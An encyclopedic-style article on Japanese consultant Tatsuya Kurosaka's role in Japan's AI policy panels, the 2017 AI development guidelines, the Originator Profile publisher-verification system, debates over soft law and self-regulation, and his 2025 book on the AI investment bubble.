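# Tatsuya Kurosaka on AI governance and policy in Japan

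## Kurosaka's career and his part in Japan's AI policy panels

Tatsuya Kurosaka (クロサカタツヤ) is a Japanese consultant on communications policy who teaches at Keio University. He runs Kuwadate (株式会社企), a consultancy that advises telecommunications operators and broadcasters. He joined his first government panel on artificial intelligence in 2016. He is a leading figure in Originator Profile, a system that lets readers check who published a piece of online information. In 2025 he published a book about the AI investment boom.

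The fullest outline of Kurosaka's career is the author's note in *The Inconvenient Truths of the AI Bubble*, Japan Book Bank's foreign-rights catalogue entry for his book of that name. He studied at Keio's Graduate School of Media and Governance, worked at Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Tokyo think tank, and founded Kuwadate in 2008. He has taught at Keio since 2016 and has sat on committees for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), which oversees telecoms and broadcasting, and for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The note also mentions committee work for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A 2021 speaker's profile, *Tatsuya Kurosaka*, specifies that he belonged to the Japanese delegation to the OECD's bodies on digital economy policy and data governance, so he was a national delegate rather than an OECD official.

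Sources give different academic titles for Kurosaka. Japan Book Bank has "associate professor", while OECD's event page, *Tatsuya Kurosaka*, has "Professor" at the top and "Project Associate Professor" in the text below. Keio's own page, X Dignity Center's *Members*, uses project associate professor (特任准教授), a title that Japanese universities usually give to staff on fixed-term contracts. The page is undated, so it is reasonable to presume, but not certain, that he holds this title in late 2026. It also lists him as deputy director of the X Dignity Center, a research hub on human dignity and technology. Keio founded the center in June 2024, according to *The Intersection of Science, Technology, and Humanities in Universities* (2024) by its co-director, Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, and the university's website still included it in June 2026. Only the catalogue note mentions a post as visiting researcher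 at Georgetown University from 2024.

These affiliations tie Kurosaka to the communications industry, which matters when weighing his arguments about communications policy but is no reason to dismiss them. Kuwadate's clients work in industries that the communications ministry regulates, and the X Dignity Center's corporate supporters include the telecoms group NTT, the public broadcaster NHK and the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun.

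### How a ministry panel works

Japanese ministries routinely try out policy ideas on panels of outside experts before writing rules. The ministry picks the subject and the members. Its officials act as the secretariat, preparing the papers, explaining them at the start of each meeting and writing the minutes. Members comment, sometimes give a presentation, and may send a deputy. At the end, the panel issues a report that is not binding on anyone, including the ministry.

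A panel's report can still lead to law. In June 2025 the minister for science and technology policy thanked the AI Strategy Council, a small panel that meets at the prime minister's office, and said the government had based its AI bill on the council's interim report from that February. The remark is in the Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). Panels also influence their own members. Kyoko Yoshinaga, who holds the same title as Kurosaka at the same Keio graduate school, argues in *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025) that companies with a seat on a government commission become implicitly committed to the guidelines it produces.

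Kurosaka's main panel was the Conference toward AI Network Society (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議), which the communications ministry's research institute ran. It replaced a 37-member conference that the institute had held from February to June 2016. He also sat on the earlier conference, and 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 第５回 議事概要* (2016), the minutes of its last meeting, lists him as a consulting fellow of the institute, so he already had a tie to the ministry when he entered the AI debate.

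*ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議及び分科会構成員一覧*, a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications membership list from about 2017, places Kurosaka on both subcommittees but not on the main conference. The main conference had 34 members, including the heads or chairmen of NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Microsoft Japan and IBM Japan. The subcommittees did the detailed work, one with 38 members on development principles and the other with 34 on the social and economic impact of AI. Twenty people, including Kurosaka, sat on both.

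### The draft guidelines of 2017

The development-principles subcommittee worked on a set of draft guidelines for AI developers, which the ministry released on 28 July 2017 together with the conference's yearly report. Their subject was "AI networking", the ministry's term for connecting AI systems to the internet and to each other. The June overview of the draft report, ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議's *報告書2017（案）* (2017), gives nine principles with comments:

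1. Collaboration. Developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with others. The comments recommend international standards, open interfaces and fair licensing of essential patents.
2. Transparency. They should pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments. The comments rule out any expectation that developers disclose algorithms, source code or training data.
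3. Controllability. They should try to test in advance whether a system stays under control, and consider supervision by humans or by other trustworthy AI systems.
4. Safety. They should take care that a system does not harm life, body or property through actuators, the parts with which a machine acts on the physical world.
5. Security. They should pay attention to security, and take measures throughout development.
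6. Privacy. They should take care that a system does not infringe the privacy of users or third parties, and try to assess that risk beforehand.
7. Ethics. They should respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The comments add steps against unfair discrimination that arises from prejudice in training data.
8. User assistance. They should take care that a system supports its users and offers them choices, with timely information and an interface that people can operate easily.
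9. Accountability. They should make efforts to account for their systems to users and other stakeholders, which includes explaining technical characteristics and listening to opinions.

The drafters deliberately chose weak verbs. Developers "pay attention", "take care" or "make efforts", and the comments mostly describe what would be desirable, within what the technology allows. It would be hard for an outsider to prove a breach. The drafters also wrote five basic philosophies, which the ministry official Yukiko Tsuchiya lists in English in *Towards AI Network Society* (2018). One is to share the guidelines internationally as "non-binding soft law", and another is to avoid placing an excessive burden on developers. Soft law means guidelines and principles that the authorities expect organisations to follow but that carry no legal penalty.

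Japan intended the guidelines for international use. In April 2016, at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu, Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, handed out a first version with eight principles and proposed that the G7 lead an international discussion, and the other countries agreed. The 2017 draft added a ninth principle, collaboration. In September 2017 the G7 ministers in Turin mentioned the guidelines in an annex to their declaration, and in October the communications ministry and the OECD held a conference on AI in Paris.

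It is harder to say how much of this reached the final international texts. The passage from Turin that Tsuchiya reproduces cites the guidelines as one example of events that had fostered an exchange of views, but does not adopt them. Yoshinaga, however, holds that the OECD's 2019 AI principles reflected the Japanese ones. The influence within Japan is clearer, since in April 2024 the government merged the 2017 guidelines with two later sets into the AI Guidelines for Business, its current general guidance for companies.

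### What Kurosaka said in the meetings

A large group wrote the nine principles, so they are not evidence of what Kurosaka himself thought. The communications ministry's minutes are better evidence because they attribute each comment to a named speaker, whereas the Cabinet Office's minutes of the AI Strategy Council attribute most members' opinions only to a "member". The ministry's minutes are officials' summaries, though, so they give the substance of Kurosaka's comments but not his exact words.

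His longest contribution was a presentation on method, given to the impact subcommittee on 23 January 2017, about how to assess AI's effects sector by sector. 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 影響評価分科会 第２回 議事概要* (2017) summarises it. He assumed that AI networking would take considerable time to develop fully. By then Japan would have changed anyway, above all through its low birth rate and ageing population, so an assessment that projected today's industries forward could misjudge the society in which AI would operate. He recommended backcasting, which means first describing the likely long-term state of society and then working back to the present. In the discussion he added that the panel should separate what was already clear in the short term from what needed a longer view, and decide which conditions were highly probable.

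Another participant at that meeting, Toyoaki Nishida, asked what would become of existing systems and the many people who work in them. Kurosaka answered that there might be work that humans need not do, and that the panel should also consider changing how people work and how services reach them. Backcasting is a reasonable method, but this answer mostly left Nishida's worry unaddressed, because describing a future goal does not explain what happens to people whose jobs are at risk during the transition.

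A month later he discussed that transition himself. 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 影響評価分科会 第３回 議事概要* (2017) records his objection on 20 February that the secretariat's scenarios had only two stages, before and after AI systems link up with each other. He said problems could also arise in between, when some regions would be well ahead of others and people who could enjoy the benefits would live alongside people who could not. He also wanted the scenarios to show how AI would fit with existing business processes.

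The draft report of June 2017 lists, among its points for attention, the problem of people who use AI living alongside people who do not or cannot. This point may not have come from Kurosaka, because the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura had raised the relation between users and non-users at the same February meeting, in terms closer to the report's. The report's division into public, personal and industrial fields may not have come from Kurosaka's January presentation either, since the 2016 conference had already used nearly the same division.

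The sharpest exchange came on 20 July 2017, eight days before publication, when the two subcommittees met jointly. The draft defined AI in a way that "may include" general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can handle many kinds of task. The deputy for IBM Japan's member objected that such systems were far off, that nobody could yet know their risks, and that even a non-binding text could in practice restrict or discourage research. Several members disagreed, according to 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開発原則分科会・影響評価分科会 合同分科会 議事概要* (2017). The legal scholar Takehiro Ohya replied that if general-purpose AI was so distant, covering it could not hinder anyone's present work, and that a system without a fixed purpose was harder to predict and so probably more dangerous. Itakura thought that leaving general-purpose AI out would discourage research more, because company lawyers and university ethics boards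 would have to judge such research without guidance.

Kurosaka supported including general-purpose AI in the guidelines. He said AI was advancing so fast that the panel should allow for general-purpose AI arriving sooner than expected. He added that he understood the fear of constraints on research, and that it was important in international discussions to get people to see the guidelines as promoting research, not as regulation. The deputy for IBM Japan called a later compromise wording better but still refused to support it.

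Events since then have supported Kurosaka on timing, but his answer to the other half of the objection is weaker. IBM had complained that a text without legal force can still bind companies in practice, and repeating that the text has no legal force does not answer that. Yoshinaga's account of Japanese soft law, though sympathetic, supports IBM's point. She writes that companies tend to comply with government guidelines because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support or stricter rules later. Many defenders of soft law think this pressure is healthy, but if so, "non-regulatory" describes the text's legal form and not its effect.

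Kurosaka was still attending joint subcommittee meetings in February 2018, but 総務省's *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025) does not list him as a member of either the conference, as of March 2025, or its AI governance group, as of October 2024. He is also absent from 内閣府's *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*, the 2024 list of the AI Strategy Council's eight members, which includes Arisa Ema and Yutaka Matsuo, who had served with him on the development-principles subcommittee. A consultant can advise officials without a seat on a panel, and the communications ministry has since taken a statement from him on online information. But the council's report led to Japan's AI law, and on AI law in general he looks like one of several dozen early participants rather than one of its architects.

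### Soft law, Japan's AI Act and the EU AI Act

Japan still relies mainly on soft law. Yoshinaga gives three official reasons: the country needs AI to make up for a shrinking workforce, legislation moves more slowly than the technology, and detailed rules could stifle innovation. Where the government sees a specific need, it adds binding rules by amending statutes, such as those on road traffic or financial trading. She concedes that this model depends on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger measures if these fail.

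Japan's parliament passed the AI Act, formally a law to promote AI research, development and use, on 28 May 2025. It took full effect on 1 September. The Act creates a strategic headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national basic plan for AI. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty if they do not. The state can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then give the companies guidance or advice. Companies that break other laws through AI, such as privacy or copyright law, still face the penalties in those laws. In June 2025, a member of the AI Strategy Council defended the lack of penalties in the Act, arguing that authorities often hesitate to use heavy sanctions in unclear cases, whereas a softer law lets them ask questions early.

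*Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the EU AI Act with Japan's approach as of 2025. Under the Act, providers of AI systems classed as high-risk, such as tools for credit scoring or evaluating employees, must run a risk-management system, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight. Authorities can act when a provider skips a required step. In Japan the same steps are mostly advice, and enforcement depends on whether a harmful result has broken an existing law. The EU may move closer to Japan's approach, since by 2025 it had declared a policy of making the Act simpler to apply.

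In Japan, the boundary of soft law is disputed. A draft code on generative AI and intellectual property would have companies either comply with its principles or explain publicly why they do not, and it invokes the spirit of the 2025 Act. In January 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation, asked in *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）に対する提出意見案* (2026) which article of the Act the code rested on and what would count as an adequate explanation.

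## Verifying who published information, and who should make the rules

Kurosaka set out his views on governing online information in a short written statement to a communications ministry panel on false and misleading information. The panel's name, デジタル空間における情報流通の健全性確保の在り方に関する検討会, means roughly "study group on keeping the flow of information in digital space sound". The statement is undated, but it belongs to the panel's first meeting, because its points already appear under his name in the secretariat's summary of members' opinions for the second, on 21 November 2023. He began by telling the panel that he was secretary-general of the association that develops Originator Profile, and much of his argument is about how society should use that technology.

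### How Originator Profile works

Originator Profile (OP) began in 2021 as the advertising group Dentsu's work on a way to authenticate advertisers, according to PPC Land's *Yomiuri and Asahi gain cryptographic IDs as fake clones of their sites spread* (2026). Dentsu then brought in Jun Murai, a Keio professor and a founding figure of the Japanese internet, to develop the specification. News publishers joined later, and the association, Originator Profile技術研究組合 (the OP association), dates from December 2022.

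The fullest description is Originator Profile技術研究組合's *「Originator Profile」の開発と社会実装* (2026), a report to the communications ministry on a trial that the ministry commissioned. The system works in four steps:

1. A publisher applies to a registry, giving its domain name and proof that it exists, such as its company registration. An outside body, for instance an industry association, is supposed to confirm the details. The publisher then receives a profile, which can also list its memberships and certifications.
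2. When the publisher posts an article, its software asks a second server for a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer computes the mark from the exact text with a secret key, and anyone can test it with a matching public key. The publisher's software embeds the result in the web page.
3. Software in the reader's browser tests the signatures and compares the signed text with the text on the page.
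4. A panel beside the page names the organisation that runs the site and the one that produced the article or advertisement. It also shows whether a third party has confirmed them and whether the text is unchanged.

The system therefore needs two separate records. The Originator Profile describes the sender. The other record is attached to the article, and the OP association's *Originator Profile 技術のご紹介* (2024) calls it a Content Attestation.

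The March 2026 report lists 17 sites that had installed OP. Eight of them let a reader check only who runs the site. The other nine, which include Yomiuri Online, the Asahi newspaper and the websites of Tottori and Aichi prefectures, also let a reader check individual pages, although some were still finishing the work. The association hopes to have 50 major organisations using OP by early 2027.

Few members of the public can have used OP yet. In July 2026 the association released a browser extension called OP Inspector, but it is a tool for developers, and PPC Land found that its Chrome store page listed 67 users. The association has yet to release a version for general users. Kurosaka has said he wants the technology to be simple enough for his 88-year-old mother, which probably means that browsers will have to build it in. The association published its specifications and code in November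 2025, at a session recorded in W3C's *Originator Profile Overview and further discussions* (2025). W3C, which sets web standards, now has a group looking at OP, but the browser makers have made no commitment.

OP also has gaps. The signature is in a web page's code, so it is not included when somebody shares a link on social media, where much false information spreads. OP does not authenticate individual photographs or videos either. The association sees C2PA, a separate standard that records the origin and editing history of media files, as a complement to OP.

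In his statement, Kurosaka said others had suggested to him that OP might help in handling the data used to train generative AI and the material it produces, and that the association was developing OP with this in mind. He did not explain how it would work. For training data, a developer could plausibly confirm which publisher a document came from and that nobody had altered it. This would help to filter out impostors, but it would not show that the publisher had agreed to the use. For AI output, a signature could show which organisation takes responsibility for a text, but not whether a person or a model wrote it. The 2026 report describes imagined uses for news sites, local governments, companies, advertisers, search engines and ordinary readers, but neither AI use is among them.

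### What a signature establishes

Suppose someone copies a signed article about an election and changes a candidate's words. If the copy keeps the original signature, the check fails because the text no longer matches. A careful forger would leave the signature out. The reader would then see no information about the publisher, as slides from the OP association illustrate, but nearly all honest web pages show none either.

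In one imagined use in the association's 2026 report, a voter is about to share a video from what looks like a major newspaper's site, notices that OP is missing, and rightly concludes that the site is fake. This works only because the voter knows that the real newspaper uses OP. In another, fake sites decline after more than half of Japanese sites have adopted the system. With 17 sites in the system, readers can infer very little from a missing profile. A failed check does not prove tampering either, since trial participants found that a script adding glossary links to an article could cause a mismatch.

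Authenticity (真正性) in this sense means that information comes from its stated source unaltered, not that it is true. If a newspaper signs a report that is wrong, every check still succeeds. The checks are still useful, because they show the reader which organisation is responsible and make it hard for the newspaper to deny having published the report. Makoto Yoshiike, Kurosaka's deputy at the association, says clearly that OP does not judge accuracy. Kurosaka's wording is less careful. He explains authenticity as 確からしさ, which can also mean how likely something is to be true, so readers could conclude that signed news is more reliable.

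OP is worst at handling true reports from people without a profile, such as a resident who posts about a flooded street. The software has nothing to show, just as with the forgery. A newspaper could check the report and publish it under its own signature, but only if it took an interest, and in an emergency there may not be time.

This matters because disasters are a main reason for public support of OP. The government began funding the association after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024, when false claims that people were trapped under rubble diverted rescue crews. In another of the report's stories, a city office tells residents after an earthquake to check whether posts carry OP, because posts with it come from responsible senders. That advice would protect residents from a fake city notice, but it could also lead them to ignore a neighbour's accurate warning.

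### Kurosaka's argument for self-regulation

Kurosaka's view of who should make the rules rests on five claims:

1. People should, as far as possible, use technology to solve the problems that technology has caused.
2. Technology already contains ideas about how to govern people.
3. A verification tool should therefore stay neutral and general-purpose, and its makers must keep it strictly apart from the governance of speech.
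4. A body such as an industry association should use the tool to apply its own rules, through self-regulation or "loose" co-regulation.
5. Any response to disinformation should be as democratic as possible in its ideals and procedures, and where a law is necessary, its makers must identify the legislative facts.

In self-regulation, an industry or professional body sets rules and applies them to its own members. In co-regulation, an industry body administers rules within a framework that the state sets or backs. Legislative facts (立法事実) are the social facts that show a new law is needed and justify its content.

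The second claim comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whom Kurosaka cites. Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software design, which he called architecture, regulates behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets. A website that requires a real name to post ends anonymous speech there without any legislature voting on it. Kurosaka applied this to his own field, warning that there is a strong risk of a verification technology being used to control speech or obstruct free and fair business.

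#### Does technology solve the problem?

Kurosaka qualified this claim. According to the secretariat's summary, he said that people interested in technology, himself included, tend to do things because they can, and that the panel should first define the problem and break it down. He also thought that the root causes of disinformation needed to be treated as well as its symptoms.

His caution was justified, because OP helps only readers who choose to check a source. Another panel member, Tanaka, reported an experiment in which about 40% of participants clicked on fact-checks of claims they already knew to be false, while people who believed a false claim tended to avoid the fact-check. Readers may well treat OP the same way, so that those who most need to check a source are the least likely to do so. The association has not settled this. It assessed whether OP works against false information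 by interviewing organisations that had installed it, and its 2026 report contains no test of whether readers judge pages better with OP.

Advertising looks more promising, since machines could check identities automatically and advertisers could stop paying sites that exist only to attract clicks, which would be closer to addressing a root cause. In the trial, ads with OP appeared beside unsuitable content 3.81% of the time, against a national average of 5.44%. But all the participating sites belonged to newspaper companies, so the choice of sites, rather than OP, could explain the difference. Non-human traffic was higher than average, at 4.72% against 1.4%, which the association attributes largely to AI systems visiting the pages. The association also concluded that using OP to decide which bids to accept would disrupt the advertising business too much for now.

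#### Can the tool be neutral?

Lessig's point is sound, but it makes Kurosaka's next step harder. If every technology embodies a way of governing, so does OP, because somebody decides which organisations can have a profile and what the reader sees when there is none. Publishing the code lets outsiders inspect those choices, but it does not give them a say in who gets a profile.

More charitably, Kurosaka may want to separate the roles so that the people who build the tool do not judge the publishers who use it. He told the panel that OP itself does not label any outlet or article good or bad. Separating the roles is a reasonable safeguard, but the association has not yet achieved it. Its summary report of February 2025 reserves OP for organisations that have a policy on publishing information, the governance to carry it out, and a record of keeping to it. Checking that a company exists is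 fairly mechanical, but deciding whether a publisher keeps to its policy requires judging its conduct.

During the latest trial, the association also stood in for the outside certifier under an invented name, something like "fictitious verification bureau". It intends to hand this work to industry and certification bodies, and several media and advertising groups have agreed in principle. The plan is to move to a distributed system with several issuers, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Asia-Pacific 2026-05-21* (2026). That would bring practice closer to what Kurosaka described in 2023.

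#### Who admits publishers, and what happens to the rest?

Giving the decision to an industry body is not unusual. The IPTC, an international standards body for the news industry, also decides which news publishers are eligible for its certificates. This approach is attractive because letting the government decide which newspapers are trustworthy would be dangerous in a democracy.

But an industry association represents its members, who may compete with a new or unpopular outlet. Kurosaka's statement includes no admission criteria, right of appeal or route for a freelance journalist who belongs to no association. Cost is another barrier, and even the organisations in the trial complained about what they had to spend on development and maintenance.

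An outlet excluded from OP loses little while the profile is an optional label. But the association hopes that search engines and social networks will use OP in their ranking, and in one of its stories an advertisers' group recommends "third-party verified media" to its members. Yoshiike has said the association does not want a whitelist that separates good media from bad, but if search engines and advertisers acted as it hopes, they would create something close to one. An outlet without a profile could then lose readers and income even if it had published nothing false.

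Kurosaka has an interest in the outcome, because a policy of letting industry bodies verify publishers with OP would benefit the association he runs. He disclosed the post, and it does not make his argument wrong, but the panel had good reason to want independent evidence. At least four other members also mentioned OP favourably.

The publishers also have an interest, since the organisations closest to the rule-making would gain most from a visible mark of reliability. WAN-IFRA's *Originator Profile cross industry project aims for safer cyberspace* (2023) quotes Riichiro Maeki, managing editor of the Yomiuri Shimbun, telling a news industry congress that publishers must present themselves as reliable and authentic sources. Yoshiike works for both the Yomiuri and the association, which lists its address at the newspaper's head office. Minutes of the panel's December 2023 meeting list the newspaper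 publishers' association and NHK as observers.

#### When is a law justified?

Asking for legislative facts is a good rule, especially for laws that affect speech, but it is also a convenient argument for anyone who wants no law. In June 2023 the business federation 新経済連盟 made this argument against new rules on how platforms handle defamation and other harmful posts, saying it would be impermissible to neglect legislative facts and regulate in haste.

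Yamaguchi, a member of Kurosaka's panel, had already cited survey results in which 77.5% of people who had come across false information did not realise it was false. This figure shows a problem but not that any particular law would reduce it, so Kurosaka could fairly have asked for more evidence. But a consistent standard would have required him to say what evidence would be enough and to ask for similar evidence in favour of self-regulation, and he did neither.

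### Shinpo's case for a statutory commission

Fumio Shinpo, a Keio professor who had served with Kurosaka on a subcommittee of the ministry's AI conference, made a very different proposal in *AI規正論* (2023). It concerns the safety of AI systems and was not a reply to Kurosaka, who was writing about who publishes information.

Shinpo wanted a law to create an AI commission and a Japanese system of conformity assessment, a formal check that a product meets set requirements. He respected voluntary efforts to comply, but under his proposal technical standards would become compulsory in practice for anyone selling AI systems or providing them as a service. He suggested that Japan either extend the PSE safety mark, which it already requires on electrical goods, to AI systems or pass a separate AI law.

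Shinpo's main complaint was that Japan had proposed AI principles early and then stopped. After the OECD adopted its principles in 2019, he wrote, discussion of actual regulation stalled. He pointed out that the economy ministry had admitted in its own 2021 guidelines that companies might have too little incentive to follow a non-binding text. He also quoted the American law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that self-regulation of AI was doomed to fail. Shinpo conceded that avoiding legislation had kept Japan in step with the United States. But he thought many opponents of legislation confused regulation with prohibition and worried about harm to innovations that did not exist. His criticism is a useful counterpart to Kurosaka's demand for legislative facts, because it means that those who oppose a law should provide evidence.

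Shinpo's argument is strong for AI products but weaker for news. An inspector can check whether an AI system keeps proper logs without judging anyone's opinions, but a state commission that decided which newspapers deserved a profile would have the control over speech that Kurosaka fears.

Part of Shinpo's model could still help with OP. Conformity assessment includes standards for certifiers, and a law could regulate certifiers without regulating articles. It could require certifiers to publish their admission criteria, treat non-members fairly and hear appeals. This would still be co-regulation, though not a very loose kind, and it would answer the most serious objection to Kurosaka's plan. Kurosaka does not say in his statement whether he would accept such a law.

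Japan has so far taken neither course in full. Its 2025 AI Act provides a statutory basis for AI policy but no penalties and no commission of the kind Shinpo wanted. The Liberal Democratic Party argued in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (May 2026) that regulation alone cannot make AI safe, and called for a combination of rules, technical controls and public literacy. Kurosaka would probably agree with much of this, but that is not evidence that he influenced it.

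Kurosaka did not compare Japan's approach with the EU's in his statement or in the remarks that the secretariat attributes to him, but other panel members did. One of them, Mori, recommended the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, as a reference for Japan because it requires platforms to be open about how they recommend content.

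## Generative AI, the investment bubble, and the data and networks AI needs

Nikkei BP published Kurosaka's *The Inconvenient Truths of the AI Bubble* on 28 September 2025. Its Japanese title, 『AIバブルの不都合な真実』, appears on a slide in his career talk *私にとっての転機と挑戦* (2025). An AI bubble is investment in AI at prices that AI's eventual earnings will not justify.

Japan Book Bank's catalogue entry is a publisher's summary, so it is weak evidence of how Kurosaka argues. He made the main point in his own words ten days before the book's publication, in *今後重視する技術とその考え方（私案）* (2025), a set of slides for a communications ministry working group on radio technology. He wrote that AI was certainly in a bubble, but there was no getting away from it. He labelled the slides a personal proposal (私案) in their title. Most of what follows about AI's need for data and networks comes from them. He had also co-written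 a book on generative AI, 『生成AI時代の教養』, in April 2024.

### Why he expects a crash to be useful

According to Japan Book Bank's summary, the book likens 2025 to the dot-com bubble of around 2000, when investors bid up the shares of internet companies that mostly made little profit. The similarities it lists are overheated investment, unclear valuations, excessive expectations, immature systems and confusion among their users. The book concludes from these that the AI bubble will burst too. Many people were already making the comparison. Smith (2025) called it impossible to ignore in *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, which Fortune published the day the book came out.

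The book treats the crash as helpful, because once the excitement has gone people can see which technologies are properly established, and those who know how to use AI well will survive. On this view, readers should judge AI as users, not as investors.

Kurosaka's earlier slides for another ministry committee, *モバイルネットワークの未来像についての小考察* (2024), help to explain this advice. They distinguish invention from innovation, by which he meant change that comes from a technology spreading. In his model, developers invent something, companies build services on it, and users later find their own needs and uses for it. If those uses prompt further inventions, society changes. A technology can fail along the way if a plan comes to nothing or a service never covers its costs. The model doesn't depend on the inventor's share price, so users could still find new uses for a technology after a crash.

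It could also do damage there. TechTarget's *The AI hype bubble might parallel the dot-com era bust* counts 14 startups that advertised during the 2000 Super Bowl, of which only three still exist in roughly the same form. The sample is small and unusual, but it shows how many companies can disappear, though not whether the useful ones survived. A startup with a good product may fail because it needs new funding in the month of the crash, while a dull competitor with cash carries on. Kurosaka's claim is more convincing for technologies than for companies, since the web outlived most of those 14 businesses.

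In the book, Kurosaka also asks readers to separate what they can leave to AI from what people must answer for. Japan Book Bank's summary gives no examples, but its emphasis on responsibility suggests that Kurosaka would draw the line by who is responsible for the result rather than by which tasks AI does badly. For example, an accountant might let AI prepare a tax return, even one better than the accountant could write, but would still have to sign it and deal with the consequences of a mistake. A line based on responsibility would also last longer, because any list of tasks that AI did badly in September 2025 is already out of date.

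### Three claims in one word

People who call AI a bubble may mean that AI shares are overpriced, that companies gain little from using AI, or that AI can do little. These claims need different evidence, and the first can be true even if the other two are false. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, describes an earlier boom in which enthusiasts were right that a technology could transform the economy, and points out that such a transformation does not necessarily bring profits to cutting-edge businesses. For example, competition could push the price of AI services so low that customers get most of the benefit.

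Kurosaka clearly holds the first claim. He cannot hold a strong form of the third, because he says that people cannot get away from AI. Storm (2025) is more sweeping in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper from the same month. He argued that very high valuations of technology companies were funding hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres and other infrastructure, on the belief that AI would raise productivity and profits. He thought there was growing evidence that generative AI was failing to meet expectations, and that it had already peaked.

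#### Are AI shares overpriced?

This question can't be settled yet. In June 2026, nearly nine months after Kurosaka's book, the economist Seki Obata wrote in *〈AI株バブル〉が崩壊するとき､資本主義バブルもまた崩壊する* (2026) that the bubble was still growing and would eventually burst, possibly triggered by SpaceX's stock market listing. He too distinguished the shares from the technology, and expected AI itself to keep advancing. He was less optimistic about the consequences than Kurosaka's publisher, and raised fears of unemployment and a severe recession.

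Kurosaka did not say when prices would fall, so their continued rise does not refute his prediction, and no later rise could. This also makes the prediction of little use to a company deciding whether to invest this year. A fall in prices would not quite prove him right either, since investors can panic about sound businesses. A better test is whether AI companies eventually earn enough to justify what investors paid, and that will take years.

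#### Do companies gain little from AI?

The evidence here is more favourable to the sceptics. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, even though the models had improved.

The 37% figure measures how many companies see an effect, not how large it is, so the average gain among those companies could have doubled without changing the figure. It also depends on which benefits managers can trace to AI. If a legal department answers questions faster with AI, the accounts may never show that benefit as an effect of AI.

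Kurosaka's 2024 slides contain a plausible explanation for the gap. He contrasted standard goods, where sellers know what to make and buyers know what they want, with new products such as 5G and AI, where neither side is clear about the need. He argued that providers of these new products have to work out their value together with customers. If he is right, a company can buy a capable AI system and not profit from it for some time, because it hasn't yet worked out what to use it for. He applied the idea to network design and gave no data on AI users, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

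#### Can AI do little?

Later results showed that Storm's idea that generative AI had peaked in September 2025 was wrong. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on only 2.5% of projects, so when Kurosaka's book came out it was fair to say that AI could rarely complete a whole freelance job. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

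The same model still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. A client who used it would need someone who knows the work to tell the good results from the bad ones. This supports Kurosaka's interest in who is responsible for what AI produces. It is also a reason profits might lag behind AI's abilities, since checking costs money.

### The data AI needs

In his September 2025 slides, Kurosaka connected the bubble to a shortage of training data, the examples an AI model learns from. He cited a glossary page by the telecoms company NTT Docomo Business on the "2026 problem", a forecast that good training data would run out around 2026. He named the AI bubble as the direct cause. Behind it he saw organisations' fatal mistake in digital transformation, which was to digitise far too little of their information and work.

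His complaint was about quality as well as quantity. Developers "overfish" data without restraint, he wrote, and an AI that has learned correlations from a huge catch cannot be reliable. He wanted data with three properties:

1. First-party, which normally means that an organisation collected the data itself. A railway's readings from its own track sensors are an example.
2. Fresh, so that the data reflect present conditions.
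3. Verifiable, so that somebody can check them.

The forecast of a data shortage looks weak for AI in general, because any shortage had not stopped agents from improving enormously by the end of 2026. It is more persuasive for specialised work. A developer can collect a great deal of public text and still have no record of how a particular pump wears out, because the factory never wrote it down or will not share it. Kurosaka's point about missing digital records applies directly to that case.

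Verifiability has the same limit here as in Originator Profile, since a verified temperature reading is still misleading if the sensor is next to a heater. First-party data raise a different problem, because they include records such as a phone company's, which can show where customers go and whom they call. The slides recommend first-party data without discussing when customers should have a say in the use of their data for AI.

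#### Chicks, pigs and the physical world

Kurosaka gave a technical reason for his doubts about reliability. He wrote that large language models cannot avoid covariate shift because they are a form of machine learning. His example was an AI that has learned to tell male chicks from female ones but cannot guess the age of a pig.

Covariate shift has a narrower meaning than this. A model learns to predict an answer *y* from an input *x*. Covariate shift occurs when the inputs it meets in use have a different distribution from those in training, while the relation between input and answer stays the same:

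P_training(*x*) ≠ P_use(*x*), but P_training(*y* | *x*) = P_use(*y* | *x*)

A chick-sorting system trained on photographs from a bright hatchery and then used in a dark one faces covariate shift, provided that the correct answer for any given image stays the same. Guessing a pig's age is a different task. The example also fits language models badly, because developers train them on widely varied material and people use one model for many tasks. The Remote Labor Index results would be hard to explain if such models could do only the equivalent of sorting chicks. Kurosaka's underlying worry is still reasonable, since a model can do well on familiar cases and badly on unusual ones, and a factory can't tell from an average score which kind it is dealing with.

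His remedy was AI that understands physical laws and does precise work in suitable settings, much as engineers use supercomputers to run simulations. He had great hopes for physical AI, which lets robots, self-driving cars and other machines perceive the real world and act in it. He took his explanation of it from the chip maker Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the subject. In Nvidia's account, developers build a digital copy of a space such as a factory, put virtual sensors and robots in it, and generate training data by simulating events such as collisions and changes of light.

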